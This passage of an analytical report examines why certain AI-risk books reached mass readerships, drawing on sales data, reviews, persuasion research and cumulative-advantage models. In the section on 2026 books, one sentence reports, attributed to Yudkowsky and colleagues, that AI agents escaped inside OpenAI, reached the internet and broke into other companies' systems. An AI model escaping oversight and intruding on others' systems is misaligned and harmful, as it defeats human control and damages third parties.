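The data also end within about three months of the AlphaGo match. The 2016 figure is probably a little high because it covers only the first part of the year, with the match in the middle of that period. A count through 2020 would be far more useful here, since seven of the twelve books came out after the data end.

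### What AlphaGo could have done for sales

*Superintelligence* reached the Times science bestseller list, and apparently sold out its first printing, about eighteen months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the match did not contribute to its early success.

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 could still have helped *Superintelligence* keep selling. At its average pace, the book would have sold about 65,000 of its 250,000 copies by then, and nearly three quarters afterwards. The paperback came out within weeks of the match. The timing was lucky for Oxford, because publishers usually set paperback dates months ahead and hardly anyone had expected a computer to beat Lee so soon.

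The AlphaGo match, the cheaper edition of *Superintelligence* and Bill Gates's recommendation of the book at a technology conference all came within three months, so a jump in sales over that period could be due to any of them. The best measure of the match's effect would be the number of hardbacks sold that week, before the other two events had happened. BookScan should have that number for the United States.

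The same week's figures would also test the timing explanation on four other books, by Barrat, Armstrong, Chace and Shanahan, all of which were available when AlphaGo won. Shanahan's looks especially well placed to benefit, as a short, inexpensive paperback by an AI professor. It had no new rival on the list until *Life 3.0*, seventeen months later. If news about AI increased sales of AI risk books in general, his should have been among those that gained most, yet it has no documented mass readership.

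The timing explanation could still hold if news coverage multiplies a book's existing sales. Doubling sales would add thousands of readers for a book that every large shop stocks, but only a few dozen for an obscure one. This seems plausible as a general rule of bookselling, but timing would then explain only how a leading book pulls further ahead, and something else would have to explain how it got the lead.

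*Life 3.0* fits the timing explanation better. It came out seventeen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but AI had been in the news again more recently. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. In July Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization, and soon afterwards he and Mark Zuckerberg argued about it in public. About a week before Tegmark's book was published, Musk and more than a hundred other heads of robotics and AI companies released an open letter about autonomous weapons.

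The six books published between November 2018 and October 2020 also came out after AlphaGo, but none has a documented place on a general weekly list. News coverage of AI may have been less favourable to them than the timing suggests. By then much of it was about biased software and facial recognition, which suited Christian's opening chapters better than Russell's argument.

The reception of Ord's *The Precipice* is hard to explain by timing. Covid-19 made its subject unusually topical just as it came out, but the pandemic also forced the cancellation of Ord's tour and closed bookshops. Readers frightened by one catastrophe may also not have wanted to read about others.

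### More books for the same readers

Timing might still account for the difference between Tegmark and the later authors if later books faced more competition for reviews, bookshop table space and readers. No new AI risk book on the list came out for fifteen months after *Life 3.0*, and then six came out in less than two years.

The list also leaves out most of the competing books. In the autumn of 2019, Russell's *Human Compatible* came out within five weeks of two other AI books for general readers, *Rebooting AI* by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*. All three were by established researchers, so a newspaper that wanted to review one serious AI book that season had several to choose from. The other two were much more sceptical than Russell's about how close machines were to human abilities.

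This bunching may be a delayed result of the news. A trade book takes a year or two to write and another year to publish, so a book contracted in the excitement after AlphaGo would have come out in about 2018 or 2019. If so, writers already at work on a book when a burst of attention comes are best placed to benefit from it, and those who start in response all publish at about the same time.

Competing books can sometimes help each other sell. A customer who enjoys one book about AI may buy another, and a shop with several can give the subject its own table. In Garthwaite's study of Oprah Winfrey's book club, the chosen authors' other books also sold more, although people did not buy more books overall.

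Crowding also can't explain Barrat's limited readership. He had less competition than almost anyone who came later. Armstrong's short ebook appeared four months after his book, and *Superintelligence* appeared nine months after. A lack of competing books may have helped Tegmark, but it wasn't enough by itself.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to anyone, on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. People had watched AlphaGo, but they used ChatGPT themselves for homework and emails, and it kept AI in the news for years. If being topical helps a book sell, the effect should be easiest to see after ChatGPT's release.

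Quercus planned the first British edition of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* for July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT and almost ten years after the American original. Barrat added a preface in which he noted how many researchers had come to share his worries, and wrote that he was frightened. The rest of the text was a decade old, so the renewed interest must have come from changes outside the book. But the reissue shows only that Quercus expected the book to sell, and the edition has no published sales figure.

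The other older titles, *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, could also have found many new readers in 2023, but there seem to be no public sales figures that compare the months before and after ChatGPT's release. Oxford's count for *Superintelligence* stops two years too early for that comparison.

Mustafa Suleyman's new book, *The Coming Wave*, did well that autumn. Its blurb calls it a New York Times bestseller but doesn't specify the list. The book warned of the dangers of AI and other fast-moving technologies. Suleyman had helped to found DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo. His reputation would have helped him in any year, but it probably helped more once the public cared who had built these systems.

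### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-documented AI risk book since 2020 is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the nonprofit that published Armstrong's ebook in 2014, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

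On the Times lists dated 5 October, the book ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose title abbreviates the book's. Both are general weekly lists, so the book would meet this report's threshold for mass readership.

Sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* look modest beside its eighth place on the Times list. The book was not among BookScan's ten bestselling hardcover nonfiction titles for the week ending 20 September, which included publication day (Publishers Weekly, 2025). David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth. The next list in Publishers Weekly gives *History Matters* a two-week total of 15,205 copies, 5,988 of them in the second week, so it sold about 9,200 in the first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* must have sold fewer than that. This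 is consistent with its Times rank because five of BookScan's top ten were cookery or self-help titles, which the Times generally ranks elsewhere.

A week later the book was outside BookScan's top twenty-five, where the lowest-ranked title sold 3,694 copies. It therefore sold fewer than 13,000 print copies in the United States in its first two weeks. E-books and audiobooks would add to this, perhaps by a lot, since the book ranked slightly higher on the combined list. These sales figures may explain why it had so few Amazon reviews for a bestseller, which puzzled one LessWrong reader.

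*Life 3.0* entered the hardcover list at number 11 in 2017, with probably fewer than 10,000 print sales in its first two weeks. Eight years later, with ChatGPT in daily use and newspapers full of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares's book entered three places higher with a much starker message. If news coverage strongly affected sales, one would expect a bigger difference. But this is weak evidence, because it compares only two books, the competition on the list changes from week to week, and Yudkowsky and Soares were less familiar to general readers than Tegmark.

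They also had a lot of organized help. Soares stressed in his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, that the book was short, was meant for a broad audience and, unlike most of their writing, had a professional publisher. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity urged members of the effective altruism movement to order early. Preorders reportedly stood at around 5,000 some weeks before publication. If most of those were for American hardbacks, they made up more than half of the first week's print sales.

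The book got far more publicity than a typical science book. MIRI had about seven people working full time on communications, counting the two authors. In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) listed interviews with CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and *The Ezra Klein Show*, and praise from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. MIRI (2025) also told donors that the interviews had received millions of views, and that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in. A commercial publisher could not run many campaigns at such a loss.

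Timing probably made some of this publicity possible. In 2013, four American news networks probably would not have interviewed the same two authors about the same argument. But the interviews and early orders also took deliberate work by people who cared about the message, and it is impossible to tell from the book's rank in one week how much was due to their efforts and how much to the state of the news.

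There is no published sales total for the book's first year. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traders in *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78% chance that it would sell between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in that time, and about a 22% chance of 100,000 or more. These are guesses by interested amateurs, but if they are right, the book probably sold less than half as many copies in its first year as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold in more than six, despite reaching a general bestseller list.

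On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) offered 1,000 free e-books and recalled that Congressman Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress that January. The Nile's bookselling page, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), gives the paperback's release date as the following day, 17 September, and quotes praise from Tegmark, among others.

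### The books of 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI news was more alarming than any from the years when the twelve books came out. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were breaking into other companies' systems by July.

Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*, published that year by OR Books and Nation Books, argued that the AI industry is racing to replace people and should be stopped. Lovely is a journalist, and the book's website displays the logos of twelve outlets, including The Guardian, Time and Vox, although a few of the pieces behind them date from before publication. He had a subject in the news and press attention, but not a large publisher. The book has no established sales total or bestseller list position. Either success or failure would be interesting, because few AI risk books have had such good timing with so little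 commercial backing.

Another book about the technology industry shows how well a topical subject can sell. In *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Bestseller!*, Gil Duran (2026) announced that his exposé of Silicon Valley's politics had entered the hardcover nonfiction list at number three, five places above where Yudkowsky and Soares's book started. Duran was a first-time author whose queries most literary agents had ignored, but an imprint of Simon & Schuster published his book and he appeared on NPR's *Fresh Air*. The book is about billionaires and democracy rather than AI risk. Readers worried about technology companies can evidently choose a book about the people who run them.

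Too much news coverage can also make a book less noticeable, because a warning that sounded new in 2014 now has to compete with many similar ones in each day's headlines. In November 2026 the philosopher Shannon Vallor opened a list of recommended books, Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying*, by asking readers whether they were tired of AI doomsaying, which was "everywhere now".

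Penguin Random House has announced *Smarter Than Us*, a book that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner often called the godfather of AI, wrote with Patchen Barss. It has the same title as Armstrong's ebook, and the hardback costs $32.

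## Tone and difficulty

Two books published in the same month, amid the same AI news, can still read very differently. Readers and reviewers often call this difference tone, a word that covers four separate things: how alarming the conclusion is, how emotional the language is, how hard the prose is, and whether the author offers hope or a remedy. An author can warn of human extinction in unemotional language, or be visibly upset about a risk they consider small.

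### Six books compared

The placings in this table are rough, and another reader might move several of them.

| Book | Alarm in the conclusion | Emotion in the language | Difficulty | Hope or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* (Barrat) | High | High | Low | Very little |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | High | Mostly low | High | Long discussion of remedies, none ready to use |
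| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | Mixed | Enthusiastic | Fairly low | A lot of hope |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* (Chivers) | Moderate | Personal, sometimes fearful | Low | Some |
| *Human Compatible* (Russell) | High unless AI research changes course | Low, with jokes | Moderate | A specific technical proposal |
| *The Precipice* (Ord) | High | Earnest | Moderate | A lot of hope, and advice |

Barrat wrote in *Our Final Invention* that "our species is going to mortally struggle with this problem", a line quoted in one review. He also wrote that doubts about a rosy future "slunk into my mind and festered". John, a lay reader who quoted that passage, was glad that the book needed no insider vocabulary. Seth Baum, a researcher who reviewed it on Scientific American's blog network, praised its "clear journalistic prose" and found its message of concern unambiguous. But he counted only about half a chapter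 on what anyone could do about the problem. Baum knew Barrat, who had cited his research and sent him a free copy, so his complaint probably deserves more weight than his praise.

Bostrom's conclusion is about as frightening. Yale Scientific (2015) called his prognosis "bleak". In one chapter title he asks whether the default outcome is doom. Chace thought he was coy about answering but took him to imply yes, unless people can control the machine or set its goals. His language is much calmer. Der Spiegel's reviewer, quoted on a bookseller's page for *Superintelligence*, called the text sober and fearless, and more exciting as a result. But Khatchadourian also found "moments of messianic urgency", and Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

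Much of *Superintelligence* is about keeping a superintelligent machine under control. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) admired this part but judged that nobody could put even the better solutions into practice soon. He also found few concrete suggestions for what society should do.

Knopf Doubleday, which published *Life 3.0*, selected the reviews on its page for journalists, so they are unlikely to include complaints about the book's tone. Publishers Weekly calls it a "smart, freewheeling discussion", and Booklist's reviewer says Tegmark lays out his ideas enthusiastically, "to the delight or disturbance of readers". The book opens with a story about an AI called Prometheus that takes over the world, and it has 51 illustrations. According to Kirkus, Tegmark thinks AI could bring societies that flourish as never before, or a surveillance state that nobody could ever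 topple.

Chivers reached the mildest conclusion of the six. In a passage reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he did not think AI would definitely destroy humanity, but thought it too likely to ignore. His language is more emotional than this conclusion. A Times Literary Supplement review, quoted on BookCurl's page *The Rationalists Guide to the Galaxy*, singled out the moment when he tells the head of a rationalist training centre, "I'm scared for my children".

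Russell warned that success in AI could be the last event in human history, but he devoted much of *Human Compatible* to his plan for machines that defer to people. He also joked about the danger, remarking that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Ord's one-in-six estimate is alarming, yet *The Precipice* begins, "If all goes well, human history is just beginning." He kept the main text readable by putting technical material in appendices and notes, which fill nearly half the volume.

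### A hard book that sold

*Superintelligence* is probably the hardest to read of the twelve books, but it is the only one with a reported total above 100,000 copies. This is surprising because difficult prose puts off people who sample a few pages in a shop, and a reader who gives up is less likely to recommend the book.

Chivers admired *Superintelligence* but called it "a damn hard read" in his 2014 review for the Telegraph. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing it that July, thought the first few chapters suited everyone but the rest was more like a textbook. He called the book "a magnificent conception" but predicted that it would not appeal to many general readers. Chace, who wrote an easier book on the same subject, complained about unexplained words such as "modulo", "percept" and "irenic". The reviewer who wrote the favourable newspaper piece *‘Superintelligence’ an enjoyable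 read* (2016) "struggled to get through many sections".

Specialists had less trouble with the book. Brundage, then at Arizona State University, found it clearer than most earlier writing on the subject, much of it conference papers. A reviewer for the website Doof Media (2015), who had followed the subject for a decade, called it dense but understandable to a layman.

Bostrom doesn't seem to have written the book for a large public. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he "didn't really have a target audience in mind" and had asked himself what an earlier version of himself would have found useful. In the preface, he had also described an audience of his former selves, which he said "could prove a narrow demographic", and admitted that he had tried to make the book easy to read but had not quite succeeded.

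He told Fitch he had three aims. He wanted people to take seriously the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in history and might threaten humanity's existence. He also wanted to break the problem of controlling such an AI into smaller ones that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of the future so they could set better priorities. The second aim explains much of the difficulty, because a researcher looking for a problem to work on needs exact terms and long lists of cases, which a casual reader may find exhausting.

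Bostrom's training probably contributed as well. When he was a student in Stockholm, his adviser used to scribble "not clear" in the margins of his papers and offered almost no other comment. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he thought this had done him good.

*Superintelligence* reached a mass readership despite being hard to read, while several easy books, including those by Barrat and Chivers, have no documented success of that kind. Difficulty may still have reduced its sales. An easier version, with the same publisher and the same tweet from Musk, might have sold twice as many copies. *Life 3.0*, the other bestseller, is much easier to read.

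The difficulty of *Superintelligence* is also uneven. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper and put off working out how to tame it. The early chapters, which Clegg found accessible, come next. Someone who sampled the beginning in a shop or online would have had a misleadingly easy introduction to the book.

### Difficulty as a sign of seriousness

The difficulty may have helped. In 2013 and 2014 many people associated intelligent machines that threaten humanity with films, and a book full of careful distinctions might have persuaded them to take the subject seriously.

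AI risk was an embarrassing subject. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Washington Post column about Barrat's book, Miller (2013) conceded that his worry sounded like "science fiction, or the ravings of a crank". Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" people.

Doof Media's reviewer thought the whole purpose of *Superintelligence* was to give the subject credibility. In the reviewer's view, the book contains little that Yudkowsky and others hadn't already said, but critics could dismiss Yudkowsky as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, and Bostrom, an Oxford professor, was harder to dismiss. The reviewer also suspected that Bostrom gave the economist Robin Hanson's ideas so much room, despite their awkward fit, because Hanson was an established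 academic. A simpler explanation is that Hanson had thought hard about a rival view of the future.

But most of the credibility in this account comes from Bostrom's job and publisher, and an easier book by the same professor from the same press would have had both. Musk and Gates also vouched for *Superintelligence*, which could reassure readers who hadn't opened it. The argument that difficult prose helped the book find readers is therefore weaker than the argument that looking respectable did.

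Some experiments suggest that needlessly complicated writing lowers readers' opinion of the author. For *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in students' application essays with longer ones, and readers thought less of the applicants. In another experiment, people who read the more complicated of two translations of Descartes judged the author less intelligent, even when they knew he was Descartes.

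These readers, though, saw the prose itself, and its complexity served no purpose. Most people deciding whether to buy *Superintelligence* had seen only its cover or a review, so they learned second-hand that it was "a damn hard read", which could put them off or attract them as a challenge. The phrase appears on the bookseller's page among the praise for the book, along with the statistician Nate Silver's remark that "every paragraph has like six ideas embedded within it". The description above them calls the writing "so lucid that it somehow makes it all seem easy". Whoever assembled the page apparently saw no harm in advertising the book as both difficult and easy to read.

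An online bookseller could test this fairly in a week by showing shoppers two versions of the book's description, one stressing that the book is demanding and the other that it is readable, and counting the orders for each.

### Bought but not finished

If difficulty mainly causes people to stop reading a book they have bought, it may not reduce sales much, because an unfinished copy still counts as a sale.

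There is little public evidence of how far people read into books. In July 2014 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg proposed, half seriously, the Hawking Index, named after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, a bestseller with a reputation for going unread. He averaged the page numbers of the five passages Kindle readers highlighted most often in a book, then divided by the book's length, on the theory that people who read to the end will mark passages throughout. Hawking's book scored 6.6%, Thomas Piketty's long economics book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* 2.4%, and Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* 98.5%.

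The e-book company Kobo can measure completion directly. Figures it published for Britain later that year showed that only about 44% of its customers who had bought *The Goldfinch* had finished it. The index doesn't measure the share of buyers who reach the end, since a few readers who all mark the last page can produce a very high score. It is also biased against nonfiction, where authors often state their main points in the introduction. Kobo's figure is more useful here because it shows that more than half the buyers of a bestselling novel can fail to finish it, and the share could easily be higher for a difficult work of philosophy.

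The closest available data on whether readers finished *Superintelligence* comes from Goodreads, where 21,101 people had rated the book, 8,111 had marked themselves as currently reading it, and 78,887 wanted to read it. Few of the 8,111 can have been partway through at the same moment, so many had probably stopped, or had finished and forgotten to update their page. Without the same count for an easier book, we can't tell whether this is unusual.

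Two thirds of the people who rated the book gave it four or five stars, and its average rating is about 3.85, a little below the 3.99 for *Life 3.0*. This is weak evidence that ordinary readers could cope with the book, because those who gave up early are less likely to have left a rating.

If only one buyer in five finished *Superintelligence*, 50,000 people would still have read all of it by the end of 2020, far more than most academic philosophers ever reach. People who stopped halfway could also have learned the main argument and passed it on. Amazon must know what proportion of Kindle buyers finished the book, and that figure would settle most of this question.

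### Does alarm sell?

In *Book review*, a sceptical piece from October 2014, the writer Piero Scaruffi jokingly advised publishers that a book could become a bestseller if it opened by warning that machines more intelligent than humans are coming soon. People would keep reading, he said, even if the rest was about Malaysian cookery. The headline of a review of *Superintelligence* on the website PopMatters suggests why such an opening might work, as it refers to the "perverse thrill" of reading that humanity might die out.

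An alarming tone does not seem to have been enough to make a book a bestseller. Macmillan promoted Barrat's *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* with a New Yorker quotation that called it "dark" and a Washington Post quotation about "scary high-tech realities". There is no evidence that it became a bestseller, while the calmer *Life 3.0* reached the Times list.

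Alarm might still help books that have other advantages. Bostrom's conclusion was as alarming as Barrat's, and his cool language may have made it easier to believe, as Der Spiegel's reviewer found. When a filmmaker describes his own dread, readers may wonder whether he is overreacting. But the two authors also had different jobs and publishers, and their books differed in difficulty, so comparing them can't show whether emotional language hurt Barrat's sales.

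Bostrom later gave Fitch a reason for restraint unrelated to book sales. If AI developers felt that people were painting them as villains, they might close ranks and deny any risk to avoid giving ammunition to "the fear-mongers". Researchers would then find it much harder to discuss safety with developers.

The best-known study of emotion and sharing is *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), by Katherine Milkman and Jonah Berger, who also co-wrote the study of bad reviews. They collected almost 7,000 articles from the New York Times website over three months in 2008 and recorded which ones made its most-emailed list. A program scored how positive or negative each article was, and people rated a large sample for particular emotions. The analysis controlled for how prominently and how long the newspaper had displayed each article.

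Positive articles made the list more often than negative ones. People also shared articles that stirred them up and tended not to share ones that made them sad. An article one standard deviation above average for anger was about 34% more likely to make the list. The corresponding increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness reduced the chance by 16%.

By this measure, both the bestsellers and Barrat's book had an advantage. Tegmark's descriptions of civilizations spreading across galaxies might inspire awe, and Barrat's warnings would make most people anxious. The study therefore gives no strong reason to expect Tegmark's book to sell and Barrat's not to.

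Buying a book is also quite different from emailing an article. Sending a link is free, takes a few seconds and usually happens after the sender has read at least part of the piece. Buyers of *Life 3.0* paid $28 for 364 pages before finding out what the book was like to read. A book's emotional content can affect that decision only indirectly, through its cover, its reviews and what earlier readers say. Berger and Milkman's results apply more directly to news about books, such as Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which was short, worrying and free to pass on, and which thousands of people shared.

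### Hope and remedies

Hope can't be essential to mass readership, because *Superintelligence* succeeded with a bleak conclusion. The best evidence that hope sells is *Life 3.0*, which treats the danger as serious but also offers several futures that readers might want to live in. *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* are hopeful too. The first offers a plan, and the second ends with a chapter on how much humanity could still achieve. Neither has a documented mass readership, although the missing sales figures could change that.

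A remedy is more specific than hope because it gives the reader something to do or at least to support. Public health researchers have studied for decades whether frightening messages work better when they include a remedy. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets recommending a tetanus injection. Some booklets were much more frightening than others, with vivid pictures of the disease. Some came with a campus map marking the health centre and a request that the student plan when to go.

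The frightening version made more students say they intended to have the injection, but fear made little difference to who went. About 28% of those with the map and the plan had the injection, against 3% of those without. The gap is large, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 59 students in these groups.

Later research gave more support to the use of fear. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest amount on average. The effect was larger when the message told people they could do something about the threat, but frightening messages without such advice didn't generally backfire.

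These experiments measured whether people took a protective step, such as visiting a health centre, and individuals have no comparable step to take against a superintelligence. Most readers of Bostrom or Russell could at best support research done by others. Participants also already had the booklet when the experiments began, whereas people buy a book before reading it, so the experiments are more relevant to what happens after a sale. A reader who finishes *Our Final Invention* frightened, with half a chapter of advice, may have little to tell friends except that it was frightening.

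### Titles and covers

Every buyer sees the title, including those who stop reading early. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* could be the title of a textbook, and its only alarming word is "Dangers." Tegmark's subtitle, *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't mention danger. Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, is the most alarming in this small group, and his book is the only one without a documented mass readership.

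The association with science fiction lasted surprisingly long. The promotional copy on Boost Insights for the reissue of Barrat's book opened with a quote from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn: "I wish it was science fiction, but I know it's not".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a more alarming title than any of the twelve listed books, yet it reached eighth place on the Times hardcover list in 2025. Some people who shared its authors' worries thought the title went too far. *The title is reasonable*, a post defending it, accepted that public outreach is biased towards sensationalism, but replied that there is also a strong bias towards assuring everyone that things will be fine.

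Chivers's book is the only one of the six whose title changed between hardback and paperback. *The AI Does Not Hate You* is the first half of a remark by Yudkowsky, who went on to say that the AI does not love you either and can use your atoms for something else. Without the second half, the title suggests the opposite of what he meant. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who appears in the book, said that "loads" of people thought it was about how AI is good.

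The official reason for the change was different. In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, Chivers said his new editor for the paperback felt that the book was less about AI than about the rationalists and wanted a title to match. Chivers, who knew little about publishing, agreed. The new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, also echoes the comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chivers added that, to be "starkly honest", the cause was probably that "the sales weren't great", though he didn't know.

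The editor was giving more prominence to something that had been planned from the start. Chivers's agency had pitched the book partly as a journey into a "very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture". The paperback's description on Hachette's page still opens with the question of whether paperclips will destroy life as we know it, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal.

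After two months, the only effect Chivers could report was that a few people thought he had written a second book. Even with sales figures for both editions, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the title, because the paperback was also cheaper and went on sale on 7 January 2021, days after England entered a lockdown that closed bookshops.

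## Chance, and what a comparison of twelve books can show

One book might outsell another because it has a strong publisher, a well-known author, a famous supporter, good timing or readable prose. Luck is an alternative to all of these explanations, because cumulative advantage, in which early popularity brings more popularity, could turn even a trivial accident, such as a radio producer having a gap to fill, into a large lead.

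Luck is hard to test because history happens only once. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagined an argument with a Harry Potter fan. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which suggests that its success was far from certain, but the fan can reply that the publishers misjudged what readers wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from publication day. If the book became famous every time, its success would be due to the book itself rather than luck.

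### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Researchers can run a small market many times, which they cannot do with the launch of a book like Harry Potter. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, visited the site, where they could listen to, rate and download any of the songs.

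About a fifth of the visitors, roughly 1,400 people, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 visitors each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and the site assigned visitors at random, so the worlds differed only by chance.

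The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 new people, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. Popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment.

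Unpredictability also rose. The researchers measured it as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group, whose members could not see what others chose, into random halves and measured the difference between them. The eight worlds differed from one another more than these halves did, and the effect was again larger in the second experiment.

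Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues treated a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

Each world in the first experiment recorded only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few early visitors could move a song a long way up the chart. In the second experiment, part of the effect came from the layout. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with AI models in place of people, and notes that the human visitors had strongly favoured songs near the top of the list. That makes the experiment a less pure test of social influence but arguably a better model of a bookshop, which puts its bestsellers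 by the door.

Songs also differ from books because people could hear a song before deciding whether to download it, while most people buy a book before reading it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Buying a book resembles choosing which song to try, so other people's choices could matter more for books than for music.

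Salganik and Watts found much the same pattern with 2,930 people from a different, mostly older group. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), participants chose images to build on, and showing them how often others had copied each image also widened the gap between popular and unpopular ones.

### What a place on the list is worth

A bestseller list gives book buyers information similar to the download counts. In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, Sorensen (2006) used mistakes in the newspaper's list to study how much being listed affected sales of American hardcover fiction in 2001 and 2002. Simply comparing listed books with unlisted ones would not isolate this effect, because books get on the list by selling well.

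Because the New York Times works from a sample of shops, it left a fiction title off the list 182 times in those two years when BookScan showed that the book had outsold the one in fifteenth place. Sorensen compared 75 omitted books that should have entered at 13th to 15th place with 44 books that did enter at those places. Sales of the omitted books fell by an average of 22.7% that week, and sales of the listed ones by 7.6%. A first appearance on the list therefore seemed to raise that week's sales by about 19%, although a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve even if the list had no effect.

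Sorensen also estimated what fraction of the previous week's sales each book kept. A first appearance on the list raised that fraction by nearly nine percentage points on average, and further weeks had no clear effect. The rise was about 35 points for eleven first-time authors and roughly zero for authors with dozens of earlier books. This makes sense if the list works mainly by informing people, since they already expect John Grisham to be on it.

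Sorensen calculated that the increase over a year was about 14% for the average listed book and 57% for a first-time author. Both figures look too high. Suppose a debut novel sells 1,000 copies in its first week and keeps 70% of its sales each week after that. It will sell about 3,300 copies in a year. A 35-point boost in the fourth week, from 70% to 105% of the previous week's sales, adds about 570 copies over the year. That is 57% of the first week's sales but only 17% of the year's. The same correction reduces the average book's gain to about 4%.

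Either way, the effect is modest. Sorensen found that a book's sales rarely took off after it reached the list, and usually just fell more slowly for a while. If *Life 3.0* sold 5,000 copies in its first week, even the boost a first-time author gets would have added only about 3,000 more. *Superintelligence* has no documented place on a general weekly list, so if its early lead led to further sales, it probably did so through conversation, more press coverage and shop displays.

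### Two identical books

A simple model shows how much luck could matter in principle. In it, two identical books start with one reader each, and each new reader picks a book with probability equal to that book's share of the readers so far.

The first new reader faces a tie and is equally likely to pick either book. If she picks book A, it leads by two readers to one, and the next reader picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If she picks B, the same odds favour B. After the second new reader, the four readers are split 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability 1/3. After one more, the split is 4–1, 3–2, 2–3 or 1–4, each with probability 1/4.

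Every split remains equally likely however many new readers arrive. Suppose that k out of n new readers choose A. Each particular order of choices has a probability of k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, where k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n+1), which is the same for every k.

In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Book A therefore ends with at least 80% of readers in a fifth of runs, and B does in another fifth, so one of two identical books takes at least 80% of readers in 40% of runs. Mathematicians call this model Pólya's urn and usually describe it with coloured balls, as in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007).

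The outcome is mostly decided early. If A leads by eight readers to two, B has only about a 2% chance of ending up ahead. Someone who saw only the final sales would naturally look for what made A better, even though nothing did.

But the 40% depends heavily on each book starting with a single reader. If each starts with ten, the chance that either book takes 80% falls to about 0.3%. Real books usually start with more than ten readers, counting advance orders and the author's friends, although those readers don't all choose independently.

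The result also depends on how closely readers follow one another. In the model, a book with three times as many readers is three times as likely to attract the next one. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a result in which one book would eventually take every new reader if it were nine times as likely. Pemantle shows that the shares of two books instead drift back to half each if every sale of one also brings some readers to the other, even if it adds a thousand readers to the chosen book and only one to its rival.

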